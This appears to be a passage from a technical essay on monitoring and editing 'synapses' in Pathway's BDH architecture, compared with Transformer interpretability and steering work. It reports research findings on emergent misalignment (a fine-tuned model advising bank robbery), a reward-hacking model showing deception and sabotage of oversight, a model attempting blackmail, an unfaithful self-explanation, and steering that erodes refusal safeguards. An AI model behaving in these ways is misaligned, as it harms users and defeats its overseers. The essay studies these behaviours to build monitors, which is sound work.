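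The model also uses the weak links that the map leaves out. Suppose 400 neurons fire with strength 1, and each connects to neuron k with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Their combined effect is typically about 2, positive or negative, which is larger than the effect of a single link with weight 1.2. So a route that looks important on the map may have had little to do with the decision. As with synapses, the remedy is to multiply each link's weight by the current activity of its first neuron and by the sensitivity of the margin to its second.

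Another gap is inhibition, where one neuron keeps another from firing. In every four-head model that Kosowski and colleagues studied, one of the four encoder blocks lacked the usual strong positive links and seemed to carry inhibitory signals. They set this case aside because they had no convincing way to separate negative signals from the model's bias against noise, but they did find that the strong negative links in their chosen block were clustered too. If the bank's model marks a letter as urgent because a neuron that normally prevents this did not fire, a map of positive links will not show why.

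Kosowski and colleagues also mention allowing synapses only where a trained connection already runs from the first neuron to the second, a restriction BDH-GPU does not have. With that restriction, a growing synapse would come close to recording a causal effect.

### Ranking neurons by activation or attribution

In October 2024, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce released Monitor, a tool close to what Pathway imagines, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Transformer model from Meta. Users could chat with the model and see written descriptions of the neurons involved, grouped by topic. These came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024), which generated a description for each of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as those of a human expert.

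Monitor could rank neurons by activation or by their estimated effect on a chosen token of the reply. In Transluce's best-known example, the model's answer was that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The neurons Monitor brought up included some for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. Both suggest an explanation for the error, since 9/11 is a date and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

The activity of these neurons explains little by itself, though, because a neuron for the September 11 attacks may well fire whenever "9.11" appears, including when the model compares the numbers correctly. Attribution is better evidence because it concerns the answer the model gave, but it is still an estimate and has the same weaknesses near thresholds as the synapse formula. When Transluce switched off neurons of this kind, the model gave the right answer. As with synapses, this result supports the explanation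 only if switching off equally active neurons for other topics doesn't help as much.

The example also shows how much Monitor depended on existing descriptions of neurons. A user who saw a wrong answer could look up the neurons involved and read what they probably stood for. A user of a BDH model who tried the same with synapses would find only two labels.

### Attribution graphs

Ranking neurons produces a list of possible causes but doesn't show the steps that connect them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to show the whole chain from the prompt to one output token.

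They first train a replacement for part of the Transformer, made of sparse features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they hold fixed the model's attention (which earlier tokens it draws on, and how strongly) and the scaling from normalisation. Extra terms correct for the replacement's errors. The effect of one feature on another's input is then the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection between them. The synapse formula similarly multiplies a connection by the activity currently passing through it. Finally, they remove features that contribute little, so that a person can read what remains.

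*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, which suggested an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", confirming that it depended on that step.

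To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. This explanation did not match the paths in the graph, which were better evidence of how the model had produced the answer.

The method often fails, however. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic has also said that understanding a graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of tens of words. A bank could spend those hours on a serious mistake, but not while the model is still answering. The graphs treat the model's attention as fixed, so they can't show why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. Where the replacement reconstructs the model badly, a path can end in an error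 term with no meaning.

BDH would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers can express what it retrieves from memory as a sum over synapses without training a separate replacement model, and the neurons that two tokens share explain why one retrieves the other. But Ameisen and colleagues built their replacement model so that people could recognise what the graph's nodes mean. An equally detailed graph for BDH would consist mostly of neurons and synapses that nobody has labelled.

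### Personas behind emergent misalignment

The most extensive diagnosis of unsafe behaviour among these examples concerns a whole model rather than one answer. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

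Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each of insecure code or wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They measured this behaviour with 44 test questions and an automated grader.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on the test questions before and after the bad training, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then added each feature's direction to the activity of the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. Subtracting these ten features from the misaligned copies reduced the misalignment.

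The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a persona as a type of person whose behaviour a model has learned from text. Several others of the ten features relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such personas in its original training, and that bad examples strengthen them because a malicious or sarcastic character is likely to give bad advice.

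This study clearly shows how far activation can differ from cause. Only one of the ten features that mattered most was among the 30 with the largest increases in activity. That feature, the toxic persona, ranked tenth by increase, while the other nine ranged from 31st to 573rd. The ranking was still very useful, because it reduced 2.1 million features to a number that researchers could test.

Changes in activity were also a useful warning. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, even though the test questions showed no misalignment at that proportion. Misaligned answers appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active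 in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model showed no misalignment on the main test, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

The result at 5% supports using the feature as an early warning, but it also means that the feature can become more active without any measured bad behaviour. An employee who saw its activity rise would have good reason to investigate, but no proof that the feature had affected the answer she was reading.

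No single feature fully explained the behaviour of any misaligned model. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a satire feature did produce errors. Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited, and suggest that improving it may require studying the connections between features.

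Looking only for increases also missed part of the cause. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features at the bottom of the ranking. Strengthening some of these made misaligned models behave well again. But weakening many of the most effective ones in the original model caused only limited misbehavior. So strengthening a feature can correct a problem even if weakening it would not have been enough to cause that problem. A monitor that lists only the most active synapses would also miss concepts that should be active but aren't.

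Features found in a misaligned model may not have existed before it became misaligned. To distinguish a pre-existing cause from a description that fits only afterwards, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona from a model before any misaligned copy existed, and compared each causal test with a random control of matching size. Wang and colleagues had partly addressed whether the features existed beforehand by training their autoencoder on data from GPT-4o's original training.

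Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had questions that reliably produced it, and had an automated grader that could recognise it. They could also compare each model with a version from just before a short period of training. When they left out the test questions and ranked features only by their activity on the training examples, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they don't know how to work out which of the 100 cause harm without already having a test for that harm.

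The same comparison should be possible for BDH. Further training does not renumber the neurons, so an investigator could measure how much each synapse differs between the old and new models on the same letters, then test the synapses that differ most. That would help the bank's employee if the strange decisions began after an update and someone kept the old model. If the model has always marked such letters as urgent, she has no earlier version to compare it with and must trace the decision itself.

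## Intervening by editing synapses or steering activity

Suppose the bank's employee has traced several wrong "urgent" labels to the currency synapse and wants to turn it down while the model reads the next letter. BDH-GPU stores only the compressed table ρ, so she has no synapse value to overwrite. She can work out what to subtract from ρ instead, but neither the BDH paper nor Pathway's explainer reports anyone doing this. Researchers have steered ordinary Transformers for years by changing their activity during a run, and they have measured the benefits and side effects.

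### What to subtract from the compressed table

To lower σ(i,j) by δ, she would subtract δ from one entry of the full table. Write this as σ − δ eᵢeⱼᵀ, where eᵢ is a column of zeros with a single 1 in position i. Since ρ = Eσ without layer normalisation, the compressed table becomes

ρ_new = E(σ − δ eᵢeⱼᵀ) = ρ − δ Eᵢeⱼᵀ,

where Eᵢ is the i-th column of E. Only the 256 numbers that belong to neuron j change, and each falls by δ times the matching entry of Eᵢ. The whole edit takes 256 multiplications and 256 subtractions.

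The edit has no effect until neuron j fires. The model then retrieves ρx, which is lower than before by δx(j)Eᵢ, and the input to each neuron k changes by −δx(j)G_y(k,i). Weakening the synapse in the graph version of BDH would have the same effect.

If the model rotates its memory, she has to edit two columns, because the synapse is one coordinate of an arrow shared by neuron j and its partner j*. The earlier arrow has length 0.72 and turns by 30 degrees per token, so after two tokens its coordinates are 0.36 and 0.62. If she removes only the 0.36, the rest of the arrow keeps turning, and nine tokens later the synapse value reaches 0.62 without any new mention of a currency.

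### Neurons that share the same numbers

The 256 numbers for neuron j hold the sum of everything that other neurons have written there, so an edit aimed at one synapse can damage another. Suppose there are only two numbers. The currency neuron writes in the direction (1, 0) and a neuron for inflation writes in the direction (0.8, 0.6). With synapse values of 0.6 for currency and 0.5 for inflation, neuron j's column is

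0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.0, 0.3).

If the employee has recovered the value 0.6 from the saved activations, she subtracts (0.6, 0) and gets (0.4, 0.3), which is exactly the memory of inflation. If she has only ρ, she might estimate the currency value by comparing the column with (1, 0). This gives 1.0 instead of 0.6, because part of the inflation memory also points along (1, 0). Subtracting (1.0, 0) leaves (0, 0.3), so a neuron that picks up the inflation direction receives 0.18 instead of the correct 0.5.

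Even the correct edit affects this neuron. Its input fell from 0.98 to 0.5, since almost half of it came from the currency memory. If the model uses that overlap, for instance to recognise letters about the cost of living, lowering the currency synapse will also make the model worse at recognising them.

Anyone with the trained weights could measure how much the real columns of E overlap. If 49,152 columns pointed in random directions in 256 dimensions, two columns would typically overlap by about 6%, and a given column would overlap with its nearest neighbour by roughly 25%. But Kosowski and colleagues found clusters in the trained connections, so neurons with related roles may well overlap more than that.

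Editing one synapse may also do too little, since the many others that grew at "dollar" would still carry the memory. A more thorough edit would remove everything the model stored at that token. If v_τ is the vector it stored and x_τ the activity at the time, the edit is

ρ_new = ρ − v_τ x_τᵀ Uᵗ⁻ᵗᵃᵘ,

where the exponent is again t minus τ. This takes about 100 million multiplications for all eight layers of the currency model, a third of what a simple implementation performs with its weights per token. It removes exactly what the model wrote, since v_τ is the vector after normalisation. It can't undo what "dollar" has already done to the processing of later words, and it deletes whatever else the model had stored at that position, such as the fact that the sentence has a subject. A Transformer allows the same operation, because its state is a list and a user can delete one entry.

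### One-time edits and holding a value down

If the employee sets a synapse to zero, it grows again at the next mention of a currency. She could make the edit once or repeat it at every token. The table below shows the synapse value after each update for the earlier example, "dollar fell against the pound", with a damping factor of 0.9.

| Token | No edit | Set to zero once, after "fell" | Held at zero | Capped at 0.3 |
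|---|---|---|---|---|
| dollar | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0 | 0.300 |
| fell | 0.583 | 0 | 0 | 0.270 |
| against | 0.525 | 0 | 0 | 0.243 |
| the | 0.472 | 0 | 0 | 0.219 |
| pound | 0.875 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.300 |

The one-time edit keeps the synapse at zero only until the word "pound" appears. It is useful when a memory has become misleading, for example when a customer has finished with exchange rates and moved on to a lost card. If the letter keeps mentioning money, the synapse soon returns to half its unedited value.

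Holding the value at zero prevents this and takes another 256 multiplications per token, but it also stops the model from using the synapse for legitimate purposes. For example, the model may need to remember that a sum was in dollars to understand the next sentence. A cap is less disruptive because it limits only extreme values, so the synapse still works at ordinary strengths. In the graph version of BDH, a developer could hold a synapse at zero permanently by deleting its pair of neurons from the mask that determines which neurons have synapses, but BDH-GPU has no such mask.

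Holding a synapse at a fixed value also interferes with monitoring. If she keeps it at zero, she can no longer use its value to tell whether the letter is still about currencies. She would have to watch the attempted updates, y′(i)x(j), instead.

Layer normalisation makes all of these edits less exact. What neuron i wrote to memory at a token is not y′(i)x(j)Eᵢ but

y′(i) x(j) (Eᵢ − mean of Eᵢ) / s,

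where s is the standard deviation for that token. A program that saved s for every token could subtract the right amount. The second normalisation, when the model reads, is harder to correct for. Suppose the retrieved vector has a standard deviation of 2 and removing the currency memory reduces it to 1.6. The model divides by this number, so every remaining memory now counts 25% more. If the exclamation mark was also pushing the label towards "urgent", lowering the currency synapse would strengthen that push.

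### How someone could test an edit

The model with the currency synapse was trained to translate, so one could test the synapse by giving the model an English sentence about the British pound, weakening the synapse before the French version begins, and measuring the probability of "livre sterling". If the synapse helps the model retain the mention of the pound, this probability should fall, while the probabilities of the other French words stay about the same. Editing other active synapses by the same amount would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. The test needs a few hundred sentences and no new training.

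Pathway has the model. Outsiders could try something similar on CodeSOTA's openly licensed Polish BDH model, but they would first have to find a concept synapse in it.

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Pathway, reports experiments described as interventions, but they change the input and not the memory directly. They alter the examples that the puzzle-solving system sees before it answers. On a puzzle about shapes nested five deep, the system solved 19 of 24 cases within two attempts when the examples went only three or four deep, and all 24 when one five-deep example was added. On a sorting puzzle with eight objects, the same kind of change raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24.

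In this system, the examples update a recurrent memory, so giving the model a better example can correct that memory. This requires no knowledge of synapses, and the model builds the new memory by its normal rules. Editing synapses is worthwhile only if it works better than changing the examples. Engdahl and colleagues keep the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't compare the two methods on BDH-CQ.

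### Merging two translation models

The closest thing to an edit in the published BDH work is a merger of two trained models, which is a much larger operation on weights. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model with 24,576 neurons to translate between English and Spanish. They made two copies, trained one further on English and French and the other on English and Portuguese, and then joined the copies into one model with 49,152 neurons. They placed tables with one row or column per neuron side by side and averaged the rest, such as the tables for reading and producing bytes. They did not train the merged model further.

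Each result is a loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next byte. A loss of 0.40 corresponds to a typical probability of 67%, and a loss of 1.45 to 23%.

| Task | Spanish model | French copy | Portuguese copy | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| French to English | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese to English | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
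| English to Spanish | 0.35 | 2.57 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| English to French | 2.21 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| English to Portuguese | 2.27 | 2.54 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The merged model translates French into English nearly as well as the French copy and Portuguese into English nearly as well as the Portuguese copy, even though nobody had adjusted the two sets of weights to each other. Neither copy could do both alone.

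Translation out of English got worse. The loss for French more than doubled compared with the French copy, and the loss for Portuguese rose by a similar factor. Asked to translate "This is a clear statement" into Spanish, the merged model once wrote "Ce récent statement está clarificative", which mixes French, English and Spanish. Its Spanish was still better than either copy's, since both had largely lost the ability to write it. A small amount of training on all the language pairs restored the model's Spanish, French and Portuguese.

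The equations suggest why the languages mix. Each half of the merged model has its own neurons, but both halves send their activity through the same 256 numbers:

Ey = E₁y₁ + E₂y₂.

Each half then takes the sum as input, including the other half's output. Both copies had learned to produce English, so their signals agree when the target is English. But when the target is French, the Portuguese half still pushes the output towards Portuguese. This explanation is an inference from the architecture. Silencing one half during a translation and checking whether the mixing stops would test it.

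The same 256 numbers cause a synapse edit to affect other neurons. The merger shows that BDH can keep some of its abilities after a very large change, but also that changing one group of neurons can disrupt the output of another. According to Pathway's explainer, BDH's modularity allows "surgically removing or adding shards" (groups of neurons). The experiment added a group. Removing the Portuguese half again, then checking whether the French recovers and what else has changed, would come closer to the precise correction that Pathway has in mind.

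The paper does not report the same merger for Transformers, so its results can't show that BDH is easier to modify than they are. The results also cover only permanent changes made before the model runs. Temporary changes to a single synapse, made in the middle of a letter, might work better or worse.

### Steering a Transformer

The basic form of steering adds a fixed vector v to the activations h of one layer, at every token:

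h ← h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from whatever v represents. A common way to obtain v is to collect activations from texts with and without a property and subtract one average from the other. Alternatively, researchers can use a feature k from a sparse autoencoder and clamp it to a chosen value c:

h ← h + (c − f_k) d_k,

where f_k is the feature's current activity and d_k its column in the decoder. With c = 0 this removes the feature, and with a large c it forces the feature on. In 2024 Anthropic clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

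A synapse edit in BDH is a special kind of steering. It changes what the model retrieves by −δx(j)Eᵢ, so Eᵢ is the steering vector, and its strength depends on how strongly neuron j is firing. The edit has no effect when j is silent, and its effect fades with the rest of the memory. Ordinary steering, by contrast, acts on every token unless someone adds a condition. The synapse edit's selectivity is useful if neuron j fires when the model needs correcting. Developers could also steer BDH in the ordinary way, by adding a vector to its 256 retrieved numbers.

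Side effects are easy to produce even with two neurons. In the earlier example, currency had the activations (1, 0), parliament (0, 1) and Korean text (0.7, 0.7). Setting the first activation to zero to suppress talk of currencies would also change Korean text to (0, 0.7), which the rest of the model will process as a discussion of parliament.

In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested steering on three character traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make things up. Given a description of a trait, their system writes instructions that encourage or discourage it and has the model answer questions under each. The trait's vector is the average activations under the encouraging instructions minus those under the discouraging ones. In two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding the vector made the model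 show the trait. Subtracting the vector reduced the trait in models that had acquired it through further training.

The vectors also worked as monitors. The activation along a persona vector just before the model began its answer correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait (coefficients of 0.75 to 0.83). Much of this correlation came from the difference between instructions that plainly encouraged a trait and instructions that discouraged it. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same kind, where a bank would most need a warning.

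Subtracting a vector during a run also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and stronger steering lowered them more. Chen and colleagues limited the change in personality with less damage to general ability by steering during training instead. They added the undesirable vector while the model learned from the bad examples, so that training would shift the model's own activity less in that direction, and removed the vector afterwards. This only helps someone who expects the problem before training, so it doesn't help the employee, whose model is already finished.

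### Whether steering beats asking

The obvious alternative to changing a model's activity is to tell it what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in one of 500 concepts. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

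score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which is zero if any grade is zero. An answer that repeats the word "dollar" forever gets full marks for the concept and nothing overall.

Prompting scored about 0.9 on average, the difference between two averages about 0.24, and sparse autoencoder features less than 0.2. The direction of a linear probe scored only about 0.1, although probes were among the best methods in the same benchmark at detecting whether a concept was present. This is strong evidence that a good place to read a concept is not necessarily a good place to change it. A currency synapse that ranks 95% of sentence pairs correctly could still be almost useless for controlling how the model handles currencies.

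The poor result for autoencoders is in dispute. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a response titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, offer an explanation for the low scores. They distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output, and found that few do both well. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and matched methods trained on labelled examples.

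Kosowski and colleagues chose the currency synapse for its response to the input. By analogy, someone choosing synapses to edit should rank them by their effect on the output rather than by how well they separate sentences. The attribution formula from the previous section ranks them this way.

A small experiment on Transformer neurons supports that approach. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about Gemma-2-2B, compares two almost identical prompts that lead to different answers. It ranks neurons by multiplying the difference in each neuron's activation between the prompts by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron, then moves the highest-ranked neurons towards their values in the other prompt. This flipped the answer in 75% of runs, sometimes with only five neurons in the later layers. Changing random neurons, or moving neurons in the wrong direction, had much less effect or the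 opposite effect.

Most of the neurons in this experiment had no clear meaning of their own, so a precise intervention doesn't require monosemantic parts. When the method changed many neurons at once, the predicted effects were larger than the measured ones, which the post's author attributes partly to normalisation. An edit to thousands of synapses in BDH would probably face the same problem. The author calls the results "highly experimental". The method also needs a second prompt that produces the right answer, and an employee who has such a prompt already has a simple way to fix this letter.

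Steering can still be useful where prompting is available. A prompt takes up space in the text, and a user can try to override it, while steering acts on the model regardless of what the user writes. But a prompt such as "please ignore currencies when judging urgency" is easy to try, and a bank should know how well it works before anyone edits a synapse.

### What steering can break

Steering a model towards caution can make it safer but less useful. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature linked to refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The model resisted jailbreaks better, but it also refused more harmless requests and did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to safety.

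Later work found that steering can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues added random vectors to the activations of several models and then made harmful requests that the models normally refused. Compliance rose from zero to over 10% in the most susceptible model. Sparse autoencoder vectors for harmless concepts had a similar effect. A bank that steers its model away from currencies could therefore make the model easier to misuse, and tests with letters about money would not reveal this.

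Removing a concept can also cause the behaviour an overseer hopes to prevent. In Gurnee and colleagues' test with the compromised executive, the model attempted blackmail only after they removed the representations of "fake" and "fictional". An overseer who saw those words on a monitor might reasonably suppress them to make the model take its task more seriously.

To find such effects, a developer has to test much more than the behaviour that prompted the edit. For the bank, this means testing routine letters with and without currencies, urgent letters, letters in other languages, and attempts to manipulate the model. A synapse edit needs the same tests. An edit to one synapse is smaller than a vector added at every token, so it may well do less damage, but it may also fail to change the decision. A useful comparison sets each method to the strength at which it corrects the same number of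 mistakes as the others.

### When to intervene

A correction that runs all the time has side effects on every letter, but it can instead be applied only when a monitor detects a problem. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations for a prompt with a vector representing a condition, such as harmful content, and steered the model towards refusal only if the match was close enough. The model refused many more harmful prompts and still answered most harmless ones, which constant steering did not achieve.

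A related method corrects only the excess. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from other characters it can play. They left the activations alone while they stayed within the normal range along this direction, and otherwise moved them back to its edge:

h ← h + max(0, τ − v·h) v,

where v has length 1 and τ is the edge of the range. This cut harmful answers to jailbreaks that rely on role-play by about half or more, with little or no loss on tests of ability. The cap of 0.3 in the synapse table follows the same idea. Finding a sensible cap for a synapse would require its values over a large number of ordinary letters, which Pathway has not published.

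The right threshold depends on what happens when the monitor is wrong. Suppose the bank's model reads 10,000 letters a day and wrongly marks 100 as urgent because of the currency synapse. A monitor catches 80 of these, and it also goes off for 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 letters. Suppose the edit corrects 70% of the mistakes it is applied to, but spoils 10% of the labels that were right:

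mistakes corrected = 0.7 × 80 = 56

mistakes introduced = 0.1 × 198 ≈ 20.

An urgent letter marked as routine may cost a customer their savings, while a routine letter marked as urgent wastes a few minutes. The edit would help the bank if both mistakes were equally bad. But if half of the 20 new mistakes are urgent letters marked as routine, and each is ten times as bad as the other kind, the edit adds 110 units of harm (10 × 10 + 10) and removes only 56.

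Sending the 278 flagged letters to a person would avoid this problem. It would take a few hours of work a day, and a false alarm would waste only the time it takes to read one letter. An automatic edit makes more sense when no person can respond in time, or when tests have shown that it seldom damages a correct decision. The bank could also have the model reread a flagged letter with a different instruction, and involve a person only if the two labels differ.

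A monitor that checks every token is more likely to raise a false alarm during a long answer. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of causing a false alarm, independent of the others, a harmless 500-token answer has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of causing at least one. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which lowers this figure, but a threshold that looks strict for one token may still interrupt a large share of harmless answers.

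The correction also has to come early enough to affect the decision. If the decision is the single word "urgent", the edit must take effect before the model chooses that word, so it can only use evidence from the letter. In a longer answer, the monitor may need a few sentences to detect the problem with confidence, and by then the model has stored those sentences in its memory. Lowering a synapse at that point doesn't remove the earlier text, so the model will tend to continue in the same direction.

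It is usually better to go back to a point before the problem and restart. This is easy in a Transformer, because the program can delete the latest entries from the list. BDH overwrites its memory, so the program has to keep copies of ρ, which take about 0.2 gigabytes each for the currency model. A copy every few hundred tokens would be manageable. Going back can't undo actions such as sending an email or moving money, so the program should wait for the monitor's result before carrying them out.

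## Whether synapse monitoring holds up at larger scale

All the published measurements of concept synapses come from one BDH model with 38 million parameters, and they cover only two labels and 100 test sentences. Larger scale could mean a larger model, a longer list of concepts or more text, and each tests a monitor differently. A currency synapse might be just as easy to follow in a model a thousand times the size, but a bank that screens a million letters a day could still get more false alarms than its staff could review.

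### Larger models

Kosowski and colleagues trained BDH models with 25 to 800 million parameters on English–Polish and English–Czech text from the European Parliament. They compared the losses with those of Transformers of the same sizes, which followed the 2019 GPT-2 design and kept up to 4,096 earlier entries in memory. Loss fell with size for both designs. BDH was easier to enlarge because the researchers only added neurons, whereas for the Transformers they also had to add layers and retune a training setting.

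Pathway tested two versions of BDH, the published BDH-GPU and an extension called BDH-GPU′, which it describes as a variant that it developed and uses internally. It claims that BDH-GPU′ matches the Transformer at every size, but the readable currency synapse comes from BDH-GPU.

The extension could change how a monitor has to work. BDH-GPU′ adds gates to the memory and combines the predictions of all layers. Kosowski and colleagues don't print its equations, but a common form of gated memory is

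σ ← fσ + g y′xᵀ,

where the model computes f and g from the current text. A small f clears old memories and a small g keeps new ones out. The invented "dollar" synapse would then fade at a different rate in every letter, and a monitor would need the gate values to calculate it. Combining the predictions also lets a synapse in layer 5 affect the output without passing through layers 6 to 8, so an attribution would have more paths to add up.

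The upper end of the comparison provides little evidence about commercial models. Every model trained on about 1.2 billion bytes, in roughly three passes through the same 380 million, so the largest had twice as many parameters as distinct training bytes. CodeSOTA rates the loss comparison "supported" but warns that loss on selected texts is a much narrower measure than modern tests of reasoning, safety and instruction following.

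The number of synapses grows much faster than the number of parameters. A model with n neurons, eight layers and four heads has 2n² synapses within heads and 768n parameters, or n/384 synapses per parameter.

| Parameters | Neurons | Synapses within heads | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 32,768 | 2.1 billion | 85 |
| 38 million (currency synapse) | 49,152 | 4.8 billion | 128 |
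| 100 million | 131,072 | 34 billion | 341 |
| 400 million | 524,288 | 550 billion | 1,365 |
| 800 million | 1,048,576 | 2.2 trillion | 2,731 |

Including pairs across heads, the largest model has about 8.8 trillion synapses. Storing the 2.2 trillion values at two bytes each would take 4.4 terabytes, while the model's parameters fit in 1.6 gigabytes. These totals don't affect monitoring a short list of known synapses, which takes the same few multiplications per synapse in a model of any size.

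Finding the synapses becomes harder in a larger model. The search for the currency synapse covered 151 million candidates in the 38-million-parameter model, and a similar search would cover 69 billion in the 800-million-parameter model. If researchers accepted any synapse with a p-value below one in a hundred million, they could expect one or two unrelated synapses to pass by chance in the smaller model and nearly 700 in the larger one. A second test on new sentences would remove most of these, so the problem is manageable, but a small test that was convincing in the smaller model would be less convincing in the larger one.

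Editing would probably become less precise too. The compressed table ρ keeps 256 numbers per neuron at every size Kosowski and colleagues tested, but in the largest model those 256 numbers represent more than a million synapse values. If the columns of E pointed in random directions, a given column would overlap by more than 25% with one or two others in the currency model and with nearly thirty in the largest model. Changing one synapse would then disturb more of the other synapses.

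Kosowski and colleagues want BDH to have a "thermodynamic limit", meaning that as the number of neurons grows, the models' behaviour settles into a pattern that no longer depends on their exact size. Similarly, the pressure of a gas can be predicted without following each molecule. With such a theory, tests on small models could put bounds on the behaviour of large ones. The paper presents this as a goal, and even if achieved, it would not be enough for the bank. A limit might predict what share of synapses respond to a single concept, but the employee needs to know whether her model has a synapse for the concept she cares about.

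Kosowski and colleagues argue that for higher-risk autonomous uses, earlier tests of a black-box model no longer count if the model has changed or the task is longer than those in the tests. By the same standard, the currency result doesn't validate monitoring in a larger model. Pathway could learn a good deal by searching each of its six model sizes for a currency synapse and testing any it finds on the same new sentences.

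### What a monitor could see in BDH-CQ

BDH-CQ, Pathway's later puzzle-solving system, has about four times as many parameters as the model with the currency synapse. Engdahl and colleagues analyse its answers to puzzles, not its synapses. They withhold its dimensions, so outsiders can't count the synapses.

Their outline of the system does show a difficulty for Pathway's proposal. BDH-CQ has a memory S, which it updates as it reads the examples, and a separate workspace H, in which it solves the puzzle:

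S_t = U(S_{t−1}, example t)

H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K).

After the last example, K, the memory stays at S_K while the model repeatedly updates H. If the synapses are in S, as in BDH, a synapse monitor would show the same values throughout the reasoning. Those values might reveal what the model had learned from the examples, but following its progress towards an answer would require reading H, whose contents nobody has published.

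The puzzle results are a reason to want both readings. Engdahl and colleagues tested the system on ConceptARC, a set of 160 puzzles grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside", with three test inputs per puzzle. The system solved all three inputs for 95 puzzles and only one or two for another 52. A model that has stored the right rule should solve all three, so the system often fails either to store the rule or to apply it. A correct reading of the memory would help to tell these two failures apart, but it couldn't by itself predict whether the next answer would be right.

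Engdahl and colleagues also write that "early experiments" confirm Transformer-like scaling for BDH-CQ in pretraining from 1 to 600 billion parameters, but they show no data for this. If it is correct, BDH-style models could reach the size of large commercial systems, which would make their readability more important. A BDH-GPU model with 600 billion parameters and the same 256 numbers per neuron would have about 780 million neurons and 1.2 quintillion synapses. BDH-CQ may use different dimensions, but no plausible dimensions would make it practical to monitor every synapse at that size.

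### How many facts the memory can keep apart

A layer stores fewer separate facts than it has synapses, even when it has billions of synapses. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that it can distinguish between √n and n facts, where a "fact" is a pattern of activity x_τ and the vector v_τ that the model stored for it. When a similar pattern occurs, the model retrieves a sum of the stored vectors, each weighted by how well its pattern matches the current one.

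Suppose every pattern has length 1 and the current one matches exactly one earlier pattern. The model retrieves that memory at full strength, plus a little of every other memory whose pattern overlaps with the current one. Unrelated patterns in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n. If the errors from t other memories point in random directions, they partly cancel and add up to about

√t × 1/√n = √(t/n),

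which stays small as long as t is well below n. If they all push the same way, they add up to t/√n, and t has to stay well below √n. For the currency model the two limits are about 220 and 49,000 facts per layer, and for the 800-million-parameter model about 1,000 and a million.

These figures are only orders of magnitude. The formal result requires

t < δn / ((C + 1) log n)

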